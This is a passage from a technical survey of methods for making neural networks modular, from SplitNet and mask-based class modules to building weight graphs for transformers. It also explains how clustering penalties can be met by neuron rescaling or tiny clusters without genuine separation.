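Designers of efficient image classifiers at first ignored this problem and fixed the groups in advance. A group convolution with g groups needs only 1/g of the weights of an ordinary convolution, as Ioannou (2017) describes in *Deep Roots*. For example, a layer of 3 × 3 filters with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights, but only 9,216 with four groups. Wang and colleagues later replaced the fixed groups with learned ones, as did *Differentiable Learning-to-Group Channels via Groupable Convolutional Neural Networks*.

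Yoon and Hwang, in *Combined Group and Exclusive Sparsity for Deep Neural Networks*, make weights compete for features by adding a second penalty to the group lasso. This penalty squares the sum of the absolute weights in a group. If two neurons both have a weight of 1 on the same feature, the penalty is (1 + 1)² = 4. If one neuron has a weight of 1.41 and the other has a weight of 0, the total squared weight is about the same, but the penalty is only about 2. The penalty therefore encourages neurons to use different features, but it does not define clusters or ensure that the separation continues in the next layer.

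*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes a newer approach, which is applied to a trained network without changing the network's weights. The method learns a transformation of the hidden activations so that one block of the new coordinates serves one task and another block serves a second task. The transformation can be a permutation, a rotation or any invertible matrix. For pretrained models without task labels, the training data are pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect, such as a sentence and its paraphrase.

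Only the permutation solves the ordering problem for a weight graph. A rotation mixes neurons, but each ReLU acts on a single neuron, so absorbing the rotation into the weights generally doesn't give an equivalent network with fewer links between clusters.

### SplitNet

*SplitNet* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2017) learns the groups and the weights together. It divides an image classifier into branches, each of which handles a group of classes with its own features. SplitNet is a closer precedent for training weights and soft assignments together than the learned group convolutions, because it penalizes the weights between groups while they rely on the task loss alone. Its penalty is a group lasso, not a normalized cut or a modularity.

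Consider the last layer of a classifier, where the weight Wᵢⱼ links feature i to class j. Let p(i, g) be the share of feature i that belongs to group g, and q(j, g) the share of class j that belongs to it. These are soft memberships, so they add up to 1 for each feature and each class. The full objective is

task loss + weight decay + γ₁ × weight term + γ₂ × disjointness term + γ₃ × balance term.

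The weight term is a group lasso on links between groups:

Σ (1 − p(i, g)) × √(Σⱼ q(j, g)² Wᵢⱼ²), summed over features and groups,

plus

Σ (1 − q(j, g)) × √(Σᵢ p(i, g)² Wᵢⱼ²), summed over classes and groups.

The square root in the first sum is the norm of all of feature i's weights into the classes of group g. The factor in front is zero if the feature belongs to g, so only links to other groups are penalized. The second sum does the same for each class and its incoming weights. Each norm covers a single row or column of an off-diagonal block, so one useful feature cannot keep a whole block from being zeroed, as it could in a coarser group lasso.

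This term affects weights and shares at once. If feature i belongs mostly to group 1, its weights into other groups shrink. If most of its weight goes to classes in group 2, moving the feature to group 2 may be the easiest way to reduce the term.

The disjointness term is the sum of p(i, g) × p(i, h) over all features and all pairs of groups g and h, plus the same sum for the classes. It is zero only when every feature and class belongs entirely to one group. The balance term adds up the members of each group and squares the totals:

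Σ [(Σᵢ p(i, g))² + (Σⱼ q(j, g))²], summed over groups.

Because the totals across groups are fixed, this is smallest when all groups are equally large.

The table applies the three terms to the four-neuron network, with a and b as features and c and d as classes.

| Groups | Weight term | Disjointness term | Balance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c} and {b, d} | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| {a, d} and {b, c} | 12 | 0 | 4 |
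| All in one group | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Everything half in each group | 6.3 | 1 | 4 |

If all three strengths are 1, the right division and the single group both score 8. The right division scores better if the balance term is stronger than the weight term, or once training has shrunk the two light links. In their patent application *Electronic Apparatus and Method for Optimizing Trained Model*, the same four researchers (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) warn that all classes and features end up in one group if the balance term is too weak.

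The procedure has four steps:

1. Start from random or pretrained weights. Set all the shares close to equal, but not exactly equal.
2. Train the weights and shares together by stochastic gradient descent until nearly every share is close to 0 or 1.
3. Give each feature and class to its group, delete the remaining weights between groups, and turn each diagonal block into a separate branch.
4. Train the branches further on the task loss and weight decay alone.

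The shares must not start out exactly equal because the disjointness term then has no gradient. With two groups, each feature contributes p(1 − p), which is flat at p = 0.5. The weight term would still shrink all the weights, and some features could lose all their links before any groups had formed.

To split several layers, SplitNet uses the same shares for the outputs of one layer and the inputs of the next. Each branch then runs from the first split layer to its own classes, and no signal can pass between branches. In residual networks, where shortcuts add a layer's input to the output of a later layer, the two ends of a shortcut must also use the same groups. All classes use the same layers below the split, since these layers detect edges, stripes and colours, which are useful for recognizing almost anything. Groups can divide again in higher layers, which gives the network a tree structure.

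With batch normalization, the weights tend to shrink under the penalty while the normalization layer's scale grows to compensate, so the penalty falls without any real change in what the network computes. Hwang and colleagues suggest dividing the weights by their overall norm inside the weight term, or switching off the scale.

### SplitNet's savings and its groups

Kim and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Hwang and colleagues report the changes below relative to the same network without the split.

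| Network | Dataset | Layers split | Parameters | Computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | CIFAR-100 | Top six | −32% | −15% | +0.3% |
| ResNet-18 with twice as many filters | ImageNet | Top six | −38% | −12% | +0.1 percentage points |

The gains in accuracy are too small to mean much, but notably the network lost no accuracy. Deeper and hierarchical splits on CIFAR-100 removed more parameters but lowered accuracy somewhat.

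The results on ImageNet depended on how much spare capacity the network had. Splitting the top layers of AlexNet, which has most of its parameters in its last three layers, removed many parameters with only a small loss of accuracy. It saved little computation because most of that takes place in the convolutional layers below. The ordinary ResNet-18 became less accurate as the split went deeper. Hwang and colleagues suspect that its layers, with at most 512 channels, are too narrow to divide among 1,000 classes, and the result for the version with doubled filters supports this.

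On CIFAR-100 they also compared several ways of choosing the groups. Random groups had the highest error. Groups based on the dataset's own categories or on spectral clustering of a previously trained network had lower error, and groups learned during training had the lowest.

SplitNet's learned groups make sense to a human reader. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 categories of five. When SplitNet divided the last layer into four groups, it put all five classes of people (baby, boy, girl, man and woman) in the same group and kept at least three of the five classes together in every other category. Random grouping would keep at least three together about 41% of the time for a single category, but only about once in 50 million tries for all 20, assuming the categories are independent. The training data contained no information about the categories, so the grouping must come from which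 features the classes share.

The branches can also run on separate processors, with a copy of the common lower layers on each. Hwang and colleagues report a speedup of up to 1.44 times.

### Modularizing while training

Each of SplitNet's branches covers a group of classes. Software engineers who want to reuse parts of a trained classifier usually want a separate module for each class. *Modularizing while Training* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) borrows two terms from software design to describe a good module. It has high cohesion, meaning it consistently uses the same weights for its own class, and low coupling, meaning it shares few weights with other modules.

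Their method adds a small mask generator to every convolutional layer. The generator receives the layer's input, averaged over all positions in the image, and computes a number from 0 up to 1 for each kernel (a filter that produces one output channel). The layer's output channels are multiplied by these numbers, so a kernel with a mask value of 0 has no influence on that image. Training minimizes

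task loss + α × cohesion loss + β × coupling loss.

Both extra losses use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two masks that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The cohesion loss is 1 minus the average similarity between masks for images of the same class. The coupling loss is the average similarity between masks for images of different classes. Mask values can't be negative, so two masks are at right angles only if they share no kernels. With four kernels, the masks (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) share one kernel and have a similarity of 0.5. If the second mask changes to (0, 0, 1, 1), the similarity falls to 0.

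After training, a kernel goes into the module for a class if the masks select it for more than 90% of that class's training images. The mask generators are then thrown away.

Qi and colleagues trained two standard networks this way on two ten-class datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). After training, they measured the coupling between two modules as the number of kernels both use divided by the number at least one uses.

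| Network | Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, modular | Kernels per module | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 92.29% | 90.86% | 17.3% | 0.18 |
| VGG16 | SVHN | 95.84% | 94.74% | 14.2% | 0.22 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 93.39% | 91.59% | 24.7% | 0.24 |
| ResNet18 | SVHN | 95.84% | 95.95% | 25.9% | 0.31 |

These modules must overlap, because ten modules with no kernels in common could each use at most 10% of the kernels on average. Together, the ten modules of a network contain 83% of its kernels on average, so a typical surviving kernel serves two or three classes.

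The cohesion loss keeps a network using much the same kernels for all images of a class as coupling falls. Ordinary networks do this without the loss, but by using most of their kernels for every image. When Qi and colleagues removed the cohesion loss, cohesion dropped as coupling fell, and the modules grew.

They also compared their method with CNNSplitter, which cuts a network into modules after ordinary training. On two other convolutional networks, CNNSplitter's modules kept 56.8% of the kernels and lost 2.9 percentage points of accuracy, while modules formed during training with their method kept 14.6% and lost 1.1 points. The extra loss terms and mask generators doubled the training time from 53 to 107 minutes, but CNNSplitter took almost three hours on top of ordinary training.

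Someone who needs only a few classes can combine the modules for those classes into a smaller network. A two-class network had 34% of the original's kernels, needed 80% less computation, and was just as accurate. Across tasks with two to ten classes, accuracy fell by an average of 0.8 points.

### Do the modules work on their own?

Qi and colleagues obtained those last figures after giving each combined network a new output layer and fine-tuning it for a few epochs. Fine-tuning can repair a module that did not work before, so Ngo, Hassan and colleagues tested the modules without it in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024). They also tested their own method, MODA, and two methods that split an already trained network. The table gives accuracies averaged over many combinations of classes, all with VGG16, and module size and overlap as shares of the full network's weights.

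| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Module size, CIFAR-10 | Overlap of two modules, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, standard training | 95.2% | | | 78.2% |
| MODA | 94.5% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 78.2% |
| Modularizing while training | 47.9% | 52.2% | 50.5% | 6.8% |
| GradSplitter (after training) | 94.7% | 58.7% | 55.3% | 47.3% |
| INCITE (after training) | 73.8% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 39.0% |

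The modules from modularizing while training fail badly here, possibly because the masks scale each channel down during training, so a kernel without its mask passes on a stronger signal than the next layer was trained on. The modules are also much larger than their kernel counts would lead one to expect, because masks apply only to convolutional layers and every module keeps a copy of the fully connected layers, which hold most of VGG16's weights.

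MODA applies the same two cosine losses without masks, directly to the activations of each layer, including the fully connected ones. It also penalizes the sum of the activations so that few neurons are active for any one class. Each class's module consists of the neurons that are active for at least 90% of that class's training images. Ngo and colleagues report that MODA takes 22% less training time than modularizing while training. On two 100-class subsets of ImageNet, their combined modules came within one percentage point of a standard network.

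On average, two of MODA's modules have about half their weights in common. Each module contains 2.7% of the network's weights, and the reported overlap of 1.4% is also a share of the whole network. Nearly all the overlap is in the early layers. Two modules share more than 99% of a layer's weights in the first three convolutional layers and less than 0.15% in the last three. An engineer deleting a class would have to keep the early part of its module, because every other class depends on it.

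The method also puts little constraint on the weight graph. Its losses keep neurons for different classes from being active at the same time, but don't penalize the weights between them. The truck neurons are inactive on an ordinary picture of a cat, so their links to the cat neurons have no effect, but those links could matter on an unusual picture that activates both groups. SplitNet deletes such links, so its branches are separate on every input.

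*NeMo* (Bi, Qi and colleagues, 2025), the successor by several of Qi's team, works on single neurons instead of convolution kernels. It is therefore not restricted to convolutional layers, a restriction that made the earlier modules so large.

Another recent design fixes the blocks from the start. In *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026), Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze place one isolated block of hidden neurons per class on top of shared convolutional layers. Their loss compares the total activity in the hidden layers with the activity in the block for the correct class:

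log(total activity) − log(activity in the correct block).

It is zero only if all other blocks are silent. The researchers train an ordinary network with this loss and then copy the weights into a spiking network, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses.

On MNIST, the network with isolated blocks reached 98.15% accuracy. A fully connected version trained with the usual loss reached 98.19% according to the text, or 98.55% according to a table caption. On Fashion-MNIST, both networks reached about 91.7%. On CIFAR-10, the network with isolated blocks reached about 66%, far below the convolutional networks above, but it is designed for low-power hardware and its convolutional part is small.

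Structural isolation shrinks the whole MNIST network by 41%, from 460,000 parameters to 272,000. Bazhenov and colleagues say it cuts the number of parameters by an order of magnitude, but that is true only of the matrix between the two hidden layers, where a dense network needs 640 × 320 = 204,800 weights and ten blocks of 64 × 32 need 20,480. The whole network shrinks less because the first hidden layer of every block still takes input from all the shared features.

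### What class labels add

A clustering penalty without labels rewards separation but doesn't determine what each cluster will do, whether the clusters are fixed or use soft assignments. In SplitNet, each branch outputs scores for a particular set of classes, so part of its function is set in advance. Its neurons can lower the task loss only by making those scores more accurate.

Deleting a branch of such a network cannot lower its accuracy on the remaining classes. Suppose a picture of a car gets scores of 4 for "car" and 2 for "truck" from a vehicle branch, and 3 for "cat" from an animal branch. If someone deletes the animal branch, the scores for "car" and "truck" stay at 4 and 2. "Car" still ranks first, and its softmax probability rises from 67% to 88%. In general, a picture that the full network classified correctly stays correct as long as its class survives. Accuracy on the remaining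 classes may also rise, because the network has fewer wrong answers to choose from.

The guarantee covers only the branches. The shared layers below still compute whatever features the animal branch used, so someone could probably train a new animal classifier on top of them with little effort. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to remove a capability permanently. Splitting the network lower down would narrow the gap, but ResNet-18's results on ImageNet suggest that doing so lowers accuracy unless the network is wide.

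Specialization in these networks is mostly a design choice. The vehicle branch recognizes vehicles because it was designed to, so its success is not evidence that separate weights lead to separate functions. SplitNet's grouping of similar classes is more informative, because the labels do not determine which classes go together.

Class labels help isolate an ability only if that ability corresponds to a set of outputs. This holds for a classifier with a fixed list of classes, but a language model uses the same vocabulary to explain chemistry and to write poetry, so no set of output tokens belongs to chemistry alone. Gradient routing avoids this problem by labeling the training data instead of the outputs.

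## Building the weight graph of a transformer

A weight graph is easy to draw for a fully connected network because each layer passes its activations only to the next. In a transformer, the layers instead change one shared list of numbers in sequence, so it is harder to decide what the graph's points and links should be, and therefore what a clustering penalty should penalize.

### The parts that matter for the graph

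A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this list the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which all the layers communicate. In GPT-2 small it has 768 coordinates. It starts as an embedding, a stored list of numbers for the token and its position. Each layer then reads the stream and adds something to it:

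new stream = old stream + layer's output.

A skip link carries the old stream around the layer unchanged. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

A transformer alternates between MLP layers and attention layers. An MLP layer handles each token separately. Its input matrix maps the stream to hidden neurons (3,072 in GPT-2 small), and its output matrix maps them back to the stream. An attention layer moves information between tokens. It has several heads that work in parallel (12 in GPT-2 small), each with four matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much a token takes from each earlier token, the value matrix determines what it takes, and the output matrix writes the result to the stream. A normalization step rescales the input each layer takes from the stream.

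The simplest weight graph has a point for every residual stream coordinate and every hidden neuron. Golechha and colleagues in effect used part of this graph for GPT-2 and Pythia, because their penalty covers the MLP matrices but not the attention matrices. The attention matrices hold a third of the weights in each GPT-2 layer, and information can still cross between clusters through them. The transformer they trained on modular addition has clusters in every component, but it has only one layer and no normalization.

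### Clusters that don't line up

Two perfectly clustered matrices can still mix everything. Suppose four inputs lead to four hidden neurons, which lead to four outputs, and every nonzero weight is 1. The first matrix has the clusters {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the second has {1, 3} and {2, 4}:

| | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Fourth neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden layer** | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | x₃ + x₄ | x₃ + x₄ |
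| **Output layer** | h₁ + h₃ | h₂ + h₄ | h₁ + h₃ | h₂ + h₄ |

Both matrices have a C of 1. But h₁ + h₃ and h₂ + h₄ both equal x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, so every output depends equally on every input. The product of the two matrices has a 1 in every position, and its C is 0.5, the chance level. If the second matrix also used the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the product would be block-diagonal.

Golechha and colleagues suggest forming modules several layers deep by matching each matrix's output clusters with the next matrix's input clusters. In a fully connected network, the two matrices on either side of a hidden layer must then divide that layer in the same way. In a transformer, many more matrices must share one division because they all read from or write to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has six such matrices per layer, counting the heads of a layer together. All 72 of them, along with the embeddings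 and the unembedding, must divide the same 768 coordinates in the same way.

Fixed contiguous blocks do this automatically if every matrix numbers them in the same order, because coordinates 1 to 192 are then always in the first of four clusters. Running spectral clustering on each matrix separately generally would not. Even with matching blocks, the unpenalized attention layer before every MLP in Golechha and colleagues' language models can copy information from any coordinate of the stream to any other.

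Skip links make matching even more important. They connect each coordinate to itself in the next layer, so they stay inside clusters only if every layer divides the stream the same way. If each layer divided the stream into four clusters at random, about three quarters of the skip links would cross between clusters. Training couldn't remove these links, because they have no adjustable weights.

### Rotating the stream

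Matching clusters assumes that the stream's coordinates are meaningful units, but the architecture gives them no special status. An MLP layer computes W_out σ(W_in x), where x is the stream and σ is the nonlinear function of the hidden neurons. Let U be a rotation matrix, so that UᵀU = I. Replace x with Ux, W_in with W_inUᵀ and W_out with UW_out. The hidden neurons then receive

(W_inUᵀ)(Ux) = W_in x,

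exactly as before, and the layer's output is U times the old output. Adding it to the stream gives U(x + old output), so the next layer also receives a rotated version of its old input. The unembedding matrix reverses the rotation at the end. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the embeddings, all the layers and the unembedding must share the same U.

Normalization doesn't prevent this if it only divides the stream by its length, because rotation leaves the length unchanged, as *QuaRot* (2024) explains. GPT-2 uses an older version, layer normalization, which first subtracts the average of the coordinates. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. But subtracting the average is a matrix multiplication, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to merge it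 into neighbouring matrices, which restores the full symmetry without changing the model's outputs.

Such a rotation can completely change the weight graph. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, a and b. One hidden neuron reads only a and another reads only b, each with a weight of 3, so C is 1. After a 45-degree rotation, each neuron reads both coordinates with weights of about 2.12 in absolute value, and C falls to 0.5. A model could therefore have well-separated parts that this graph doesn't show.

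In practice, trained models do favour some coordinates of the residual stream. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rule out layer normalization and rounding errors as causes and tentatively attribute the effect to the Adam optimizer's separate scaling of each weight's step. A follow-up, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, points out that if a network's parameters were rotated before training and rotated back afterwards, plain stochastic gradient descent would produce the same model as without the rotation, but Adam would produce a different one. So the coordinates of a trained model's residual stream aren't arbitrary, but this is no reason to expect them to separate the model's functions.

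A clustering penalty also favours particular axes, because rotating the stream changes C. This is harmless when a model trains with the penalty from the start, because the randomly initialized coordinates are interchangeable, like hidden neurons. For a pretrained model, one could search for the rotation that gives the highest C and apply it before fine-tuning. The rotation wouldn't change the model's outputs, and the penalty might then have to change the weights less. Golechha and colleagues don't report trying this.

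### Heads as points

Attention has another symmetry inside each head. Let W_Q and W_K be a head's query and key matrices, each with 768 rows and 64 columns in GPT-2 small. Apart from a constant factor, the attention score between tokens i and j is

xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼ.

The query and key matrices matter only through their product, W_Q W_Kᵀ. Rotating the columns of both matrices in the same way doesn't change this product, because (W_Q U)(W_K U)ᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) note in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the value and output matrices likewise matter only through their product. A single weight in any of these four matrices therefore has no fixed meaning.

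*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that a model can rotate its stream, rotate the dimensions inside its heads and reorder its hidden neurons without changing what it computes. Each symmetry limits what can serve as a point in the graph:

| Possible point | What can change without affecting the outputs | Is it a stable unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Stream coordinate | One rotation shared by the whole model | Only if training fixes the axes |
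| Dimension inside a head | A separate rotation in each head | No |
| Whole head | The order of the heads in a layer | Yes |
| Hidden MLP neuron | The order of the neurons in a layer | Yes |

(ReLU neurons can also be rescaled, which changes the size of their links.)

One solution is to treat each head as a single point. The strength of the link between a stream coordinate and a head can then be the sum of the 64 squared weights that connect them in one of the head's matrices. Rotations inside the head don't change this sum. The measure isn't perfect, because stretching the value matrix and shrinking the output matrix to compensate still changes it.

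If each attention head is a single point in the graph, the clusterability loss would be easy to extend to attention. With four clusters in GPT-2 small, each cluster would contain 192 residual stream coordinates and three heads per layer, and the loss would penalize weights that connect a head to coordinates in other clusters. If the code for Golechha and colleagues' modular-addition model stores its four heads one after another, the four contiguous clusters coincide with the heads. The drawback is that a head can't be split between clusters, even though it may do several unrelated things.

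Another solution is to use the products themselves as links between stream coordinates. This removes the arbitrary dimensions inside the heads, although rotating the stream still changes every link. It also makes the graph much larger. Each product has 589,824 entries, while the two matrices that form it have 98,304 weights in total. GPT-2 small has 144 heads with two such products each, which gives about 170 million links, more than the roughly 124 million weights in the entire model.

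### Virtual weights between components

A third option removes the stream coordinates from the graph by multiplying the matrix a component uses to write to the stream by the matrix a later component uses to read from it. The product, called a virtual weight, measures the direct connection between the two components. Rotating the stream by U does not change the virtual weight, because (M_read Uᵀ)(U M_write) = M_read M_write. Skip links also no longer need separate treatment. They keep everything written to the stream available to later layers, so each component has a virtual weight to every later one.

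Virtual weights also account for cancellation. Suppose a hidden neuron adds 3 to coordinate a and 1 to coordinate b, and a later neuron reads them with weights of 1 and −3. In a graph of absolute weights, two paths connect these neurons, but the virtual weight is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = 0, so the first neuron has no direct effect on the second.

Wang (2026) uses this idea in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* to map all the heads, neurons and embeddings of seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. The strength of a link is the coupling coefficient,

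‖M_read M_write‖ ÷ (‖M_read‖ × ‖M_write‖),

where ‖ ‖ again stands for the norm. For two neurons, this is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. It ranges from 0 to 1, and its square averages 1/d for random directions in a stream with d coordinates. Rotations inside heads don't affect it.

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of attention heads in different layers. The earlier head in each pair can influence the later one's queries, keys or values, which gives 28,512 possible links. Nearly half have a coupling well above chance, so a graph of all these would be very dense. Wang keeps only the 1,051 links that are unusually strong for their type and the number of layers they span. The Louvain algorithm divides the resulting graph into five communities, and the division is stable across ten random starts.

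Each community spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so the algorithm hasn't just separated early layers from late ones. One community of 30 heads includes all five induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Wang tested this community on sequences of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, where a model that can copy predicts the second half much better than the first. Freezing the outputs of the 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of this improvement, while freezing only the induction heads removed 60.8%. Freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the community removed a median of 1.9%.

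This is good evidence that the graph reflects how the model works. It is stronger evidence than the communities alone, since Louvain also finds communities in random graphs. But it doesn't show that the communities are separate enough to study in isolation. Wang tested only the community whose function was already known, and the clustered graph left out more than 96% of the possible links. Together, those weaker links could carry a lot of information between communities.

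The coupling coefficient could also serve as a training penalty, because it changes smoothly with the weights. By a rough count, computing it for all 28,512 head-to-head links takes about as many multiplications as running GPT-2 small on one passage of 1,024 tokens. This adds little computation when a training batch contains many such passages. Nobody appears to have trained a transformer with a penalty on virtual weights between clusters.

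### Normalization as a hidden link

Even if no weight connects two clusters, they can influence each other through normalization. Suppose the residual stream has four coordinates, two in each cluster, and all equal 1. Their root mean square is also 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. If the two coordinates in the second cluster rise to 3, the root mean square becomes √5, and the first cluster's normalized values fall from 1 to about 0.45. No clustering penalty on the weight matrices can prevent this. Normalizing each cluster separately would prevent it, but would also change what a pretrained model computes.

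*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) deals with this problem by splitting layer normalization into two steps. The first computes the variance of the coordinates and stores it as an extra point in the graph. The second divides every coordinate by a factor that depends on this point. Without the extra point, a layer normalization in GPT-2 small needs a link from each of the 768 coordinates to every other, or almost 590,000 links. With it, the graph needs only 768 links into the point, 768 out of it, and a link from each coordinate to itself. The clusters still influence each other, but only through this point.

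They also draw the skip links, by treating the stream as an input that every layer passes on to the next. This works for their graph, which measures how strongly activations affect one another. In a graph of raw weights, the strength of a skip link would be arbitrary, because it is always 1, while the weights that write to the stream can be scaled up together with almost no effect on the model's outputs. For example, doubling the embeddings and everything the layers write doubles the stream, but the next normalization reverses this.

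### Links from measured interactions

A large weight or virtual weight shows only that one part of a model could influence another. Wang acknowledges that the map doesn't show which connections the model uses on a given input. Bushnaq and colleagues instead measure interactions while the model processes data. They first replace the coordinates of each layer with new directions:

1. Find the directions along which the layer's activations vary, discard those with almost no variation, and rescale the rest to equal variance.
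2. Calculate how strongly each remaining direction affects the next layer, and discard those with almost no effect.
3. Rotate the remaining directions so that each interacts with as few directions in the next layer as possible, and scale them by the size of their effect.

The third step is a reasonable guess, since the researchers haven't proved that their rotation gives the sparsest interactions. Bushnaq and colleagues' theoretical paper shows that a closely related choice of directions stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, apart from reflections and some exceptional cases, so it doesn't depend on the residual stream's arbitrary axes.

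The links come from a method called integrated gradients. For one input, it increases all the layer's activations together from zero to their actual values, averages the gradient of a later feature with respect to an earlier one along the way, and multiplies this average by the earlier feature's activation. The strength of a link is the root mean square of this product over the dataset. For a linear layer, the strength equals the absolute weight times the typical size of the activation. A weight of 1 from a feature of typical size 2 therefore gives a stronger link (2) than a weight of 3 from a feature of typical size 0.1 (0.3), although a graph of raw weights would rank the weight of 3 higher.

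To find modules, Bushnaq and colleagues take the logarithm of each link's strength relative to a cutoff, the smallest link strength that matters for performance. They base this on a heuristic argument in their theoretical paper about how far the parameters of one module can vary without affecting another. By that argument, two independent connections that are each 10 times the cutoff tie modules together as much as a single connection of 100 times the cutoff. Squaring the weights, as C does, would count the single connection 50 times as much as the other two combined. A network with many small cross-cluster weights, such as the fine-tuned Pythia-70m, might therefore look much less modular on a logarithmic measure.

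In one of five transformers trained on modular addition, the modules the researchers found mostly separated the frequencies the model used to represent numbers. However, they had chosen this model as the clearest example and adjusted the clustering algorithm for it, and they conclude that their search for modules isn't reliable. In GPT-2 small, they could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions while raising the loss by no more than 0.1, but they found no evidence of modularity in the remaining graph.

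Wang's communities in the same model don't necessarily contradict this, because they consist of heads, which the architecture keeps separate. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for modules among directions in the residual stream. They assumed that the stream has no more features than dimensions, which they suspect is wrong for language models. Their method would also be a poor training penalty, because computing the new directions for GPT-2 small took about 24 GPU-hours and the directions would change as the weights changed.

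Some newer graphs link parts of a transformer by how their activations vary together. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) records the residual stream on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, links each coordinate to the 20 others it correlates with most strongly, and finds between 6 and 87 communities per layer. This graph depends on the stream's axes, as the raw weight graph does. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) avoids that problem by building its graph from the activations of whole heads. But correlations are poor evidence of whether parts are separate, because two unconnected parts can still respond to the same words.

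*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses heads as points and links them with pairwise interaction scores. The heads form more distinct communities when the scores measure how far heads preserve information than when they measure how heads combine it. A penalty on one type of interaction might therefore leave the other unchanged.

Changing the architecture is another way to get a well-defined graph. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) presents a language model in which products of parameter matrices directly define links between neurons. This graph developed positive modularity during training, without a clustering penalty. After the researchers removed weak links, the remaining 46,820 formed a dense core with a sparser periphery. They consider this consistent with a modular structure, but a core that connects to everything else would make the parts difficult to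 separate.

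## How a network can satisfy the penalty without becoming modular

Every penalty so far is a formula computed from the weights, and training lowers it through whatever change raises the task loss least. Some of these changes don't separate the network's parts. The same changes can also make an ordinary network look modular when its modularity is measured.

### Rescaling neurons

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 multiplies its output by 10, because max(0, 10x) = 10 × max(0, x). Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change, so the network still computes the same function.

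This freedom is enough to change C a great deal. Suppose neuron A has most of its incoming weight inside its own cluster, and neuron B has most of its incoming weight from another cluster:

| Neuron | Inside weight | Cross-cluster weight | Inside, rescaled | Cross-cluster, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (inputs × 10) | 3 | 1 | 30 | 10 |
| B (inputs × 0.1) | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Rescaling raises C from (9 + 1)/20 = 0.5 to 900.01/1000.1, or about 0.90. A matrix's C is the average of its neurons' scores, here 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, weighted by the squared size of each neuron's incoming weights. Rescaling changes the weighting but not the scores. A single neuron that takes input only from its own cluster could therefore bring a whole matrix's C close to 1 if its incoming weights were large enough.

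Gradient descent on C enlarges the incoming weights of neurons that score above the matrix's average and shrinks those of neurons that score below it. Filan and colleagues expected the same from their eigenvalue penalty, because a network with more weights near zero is easier to cut into clusters.

The compensating changes make B's outgoing weights dominate the next matrix. If A's outgoing weights also go mostly to its own cluster and B's mostly to the other one, the next matrix's C falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The two scores still add up to 1, so rescaling doesn't reduce a penalty on both matrices. But if A's outgoing weights go mostly to the other cluster and B's mostly to its own, both scores rise to 0.9. The network is no more modular than before. If we multiply the squared weights along each two-step path, only 9% of the total lies on paths that stay inside one cluster, with or without rescaling.

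Filan and colleagues remove this freedom after every training step. They go through the hidden layers in order and do the following for each neuron:

1. Compute x, the norm of its incoming weights and bias taken together.
2. If x isn't zero, multiply the incoming weights and bias by √2/x.
3. Multiply the outgoing weights by x/√2.

They chose √2 to match He initialization, a standard way to set the starting weights of ReLU networks. It draws a neuron's n incoming weights with variance 2/n, so their squares add up to about 2 and their norm is about √2. In the example, the reset gives A and B equal norms however they were scaled before, and C returns to 0.5.

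Golechha and colleagues describe no such reset for their 2025 loss. C stays the same when a whole matrix is rescaled, but it can change when single neurons are rescaled. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, would help because this rescaling makes the squared weights much larger. If the squares of the incoming weights add up to 10 for both A and B, and so do the squares of the outgoing weights, the total is 40, and the rescaling above raises it to 2,000. Golechha and colleagues list weight decay only for their modular-addition transformer. GPT-2 and Pythia use a smooth relative of ReLU that doesn't allow exact rescaling, so the image classifiers are the most vulnerable to the problem. Recomputing their C after a norm reset would take only seconds and would show how much of it comes from rescaling.

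### Tiny clusters

Some of the MLPs that Filan and colleagues trained with an L2 penalty had n-cuts close to zero, compared with about 11 for random clusters, seemingly because small groups of neurons had become nearly disconnected from the rest of the network. The researchers felt the score didn't describe most of the network, so they retrained these MLPs until the n-cut was well above zero. This is reasonable, but it means their published L2 results come from a selected sample.

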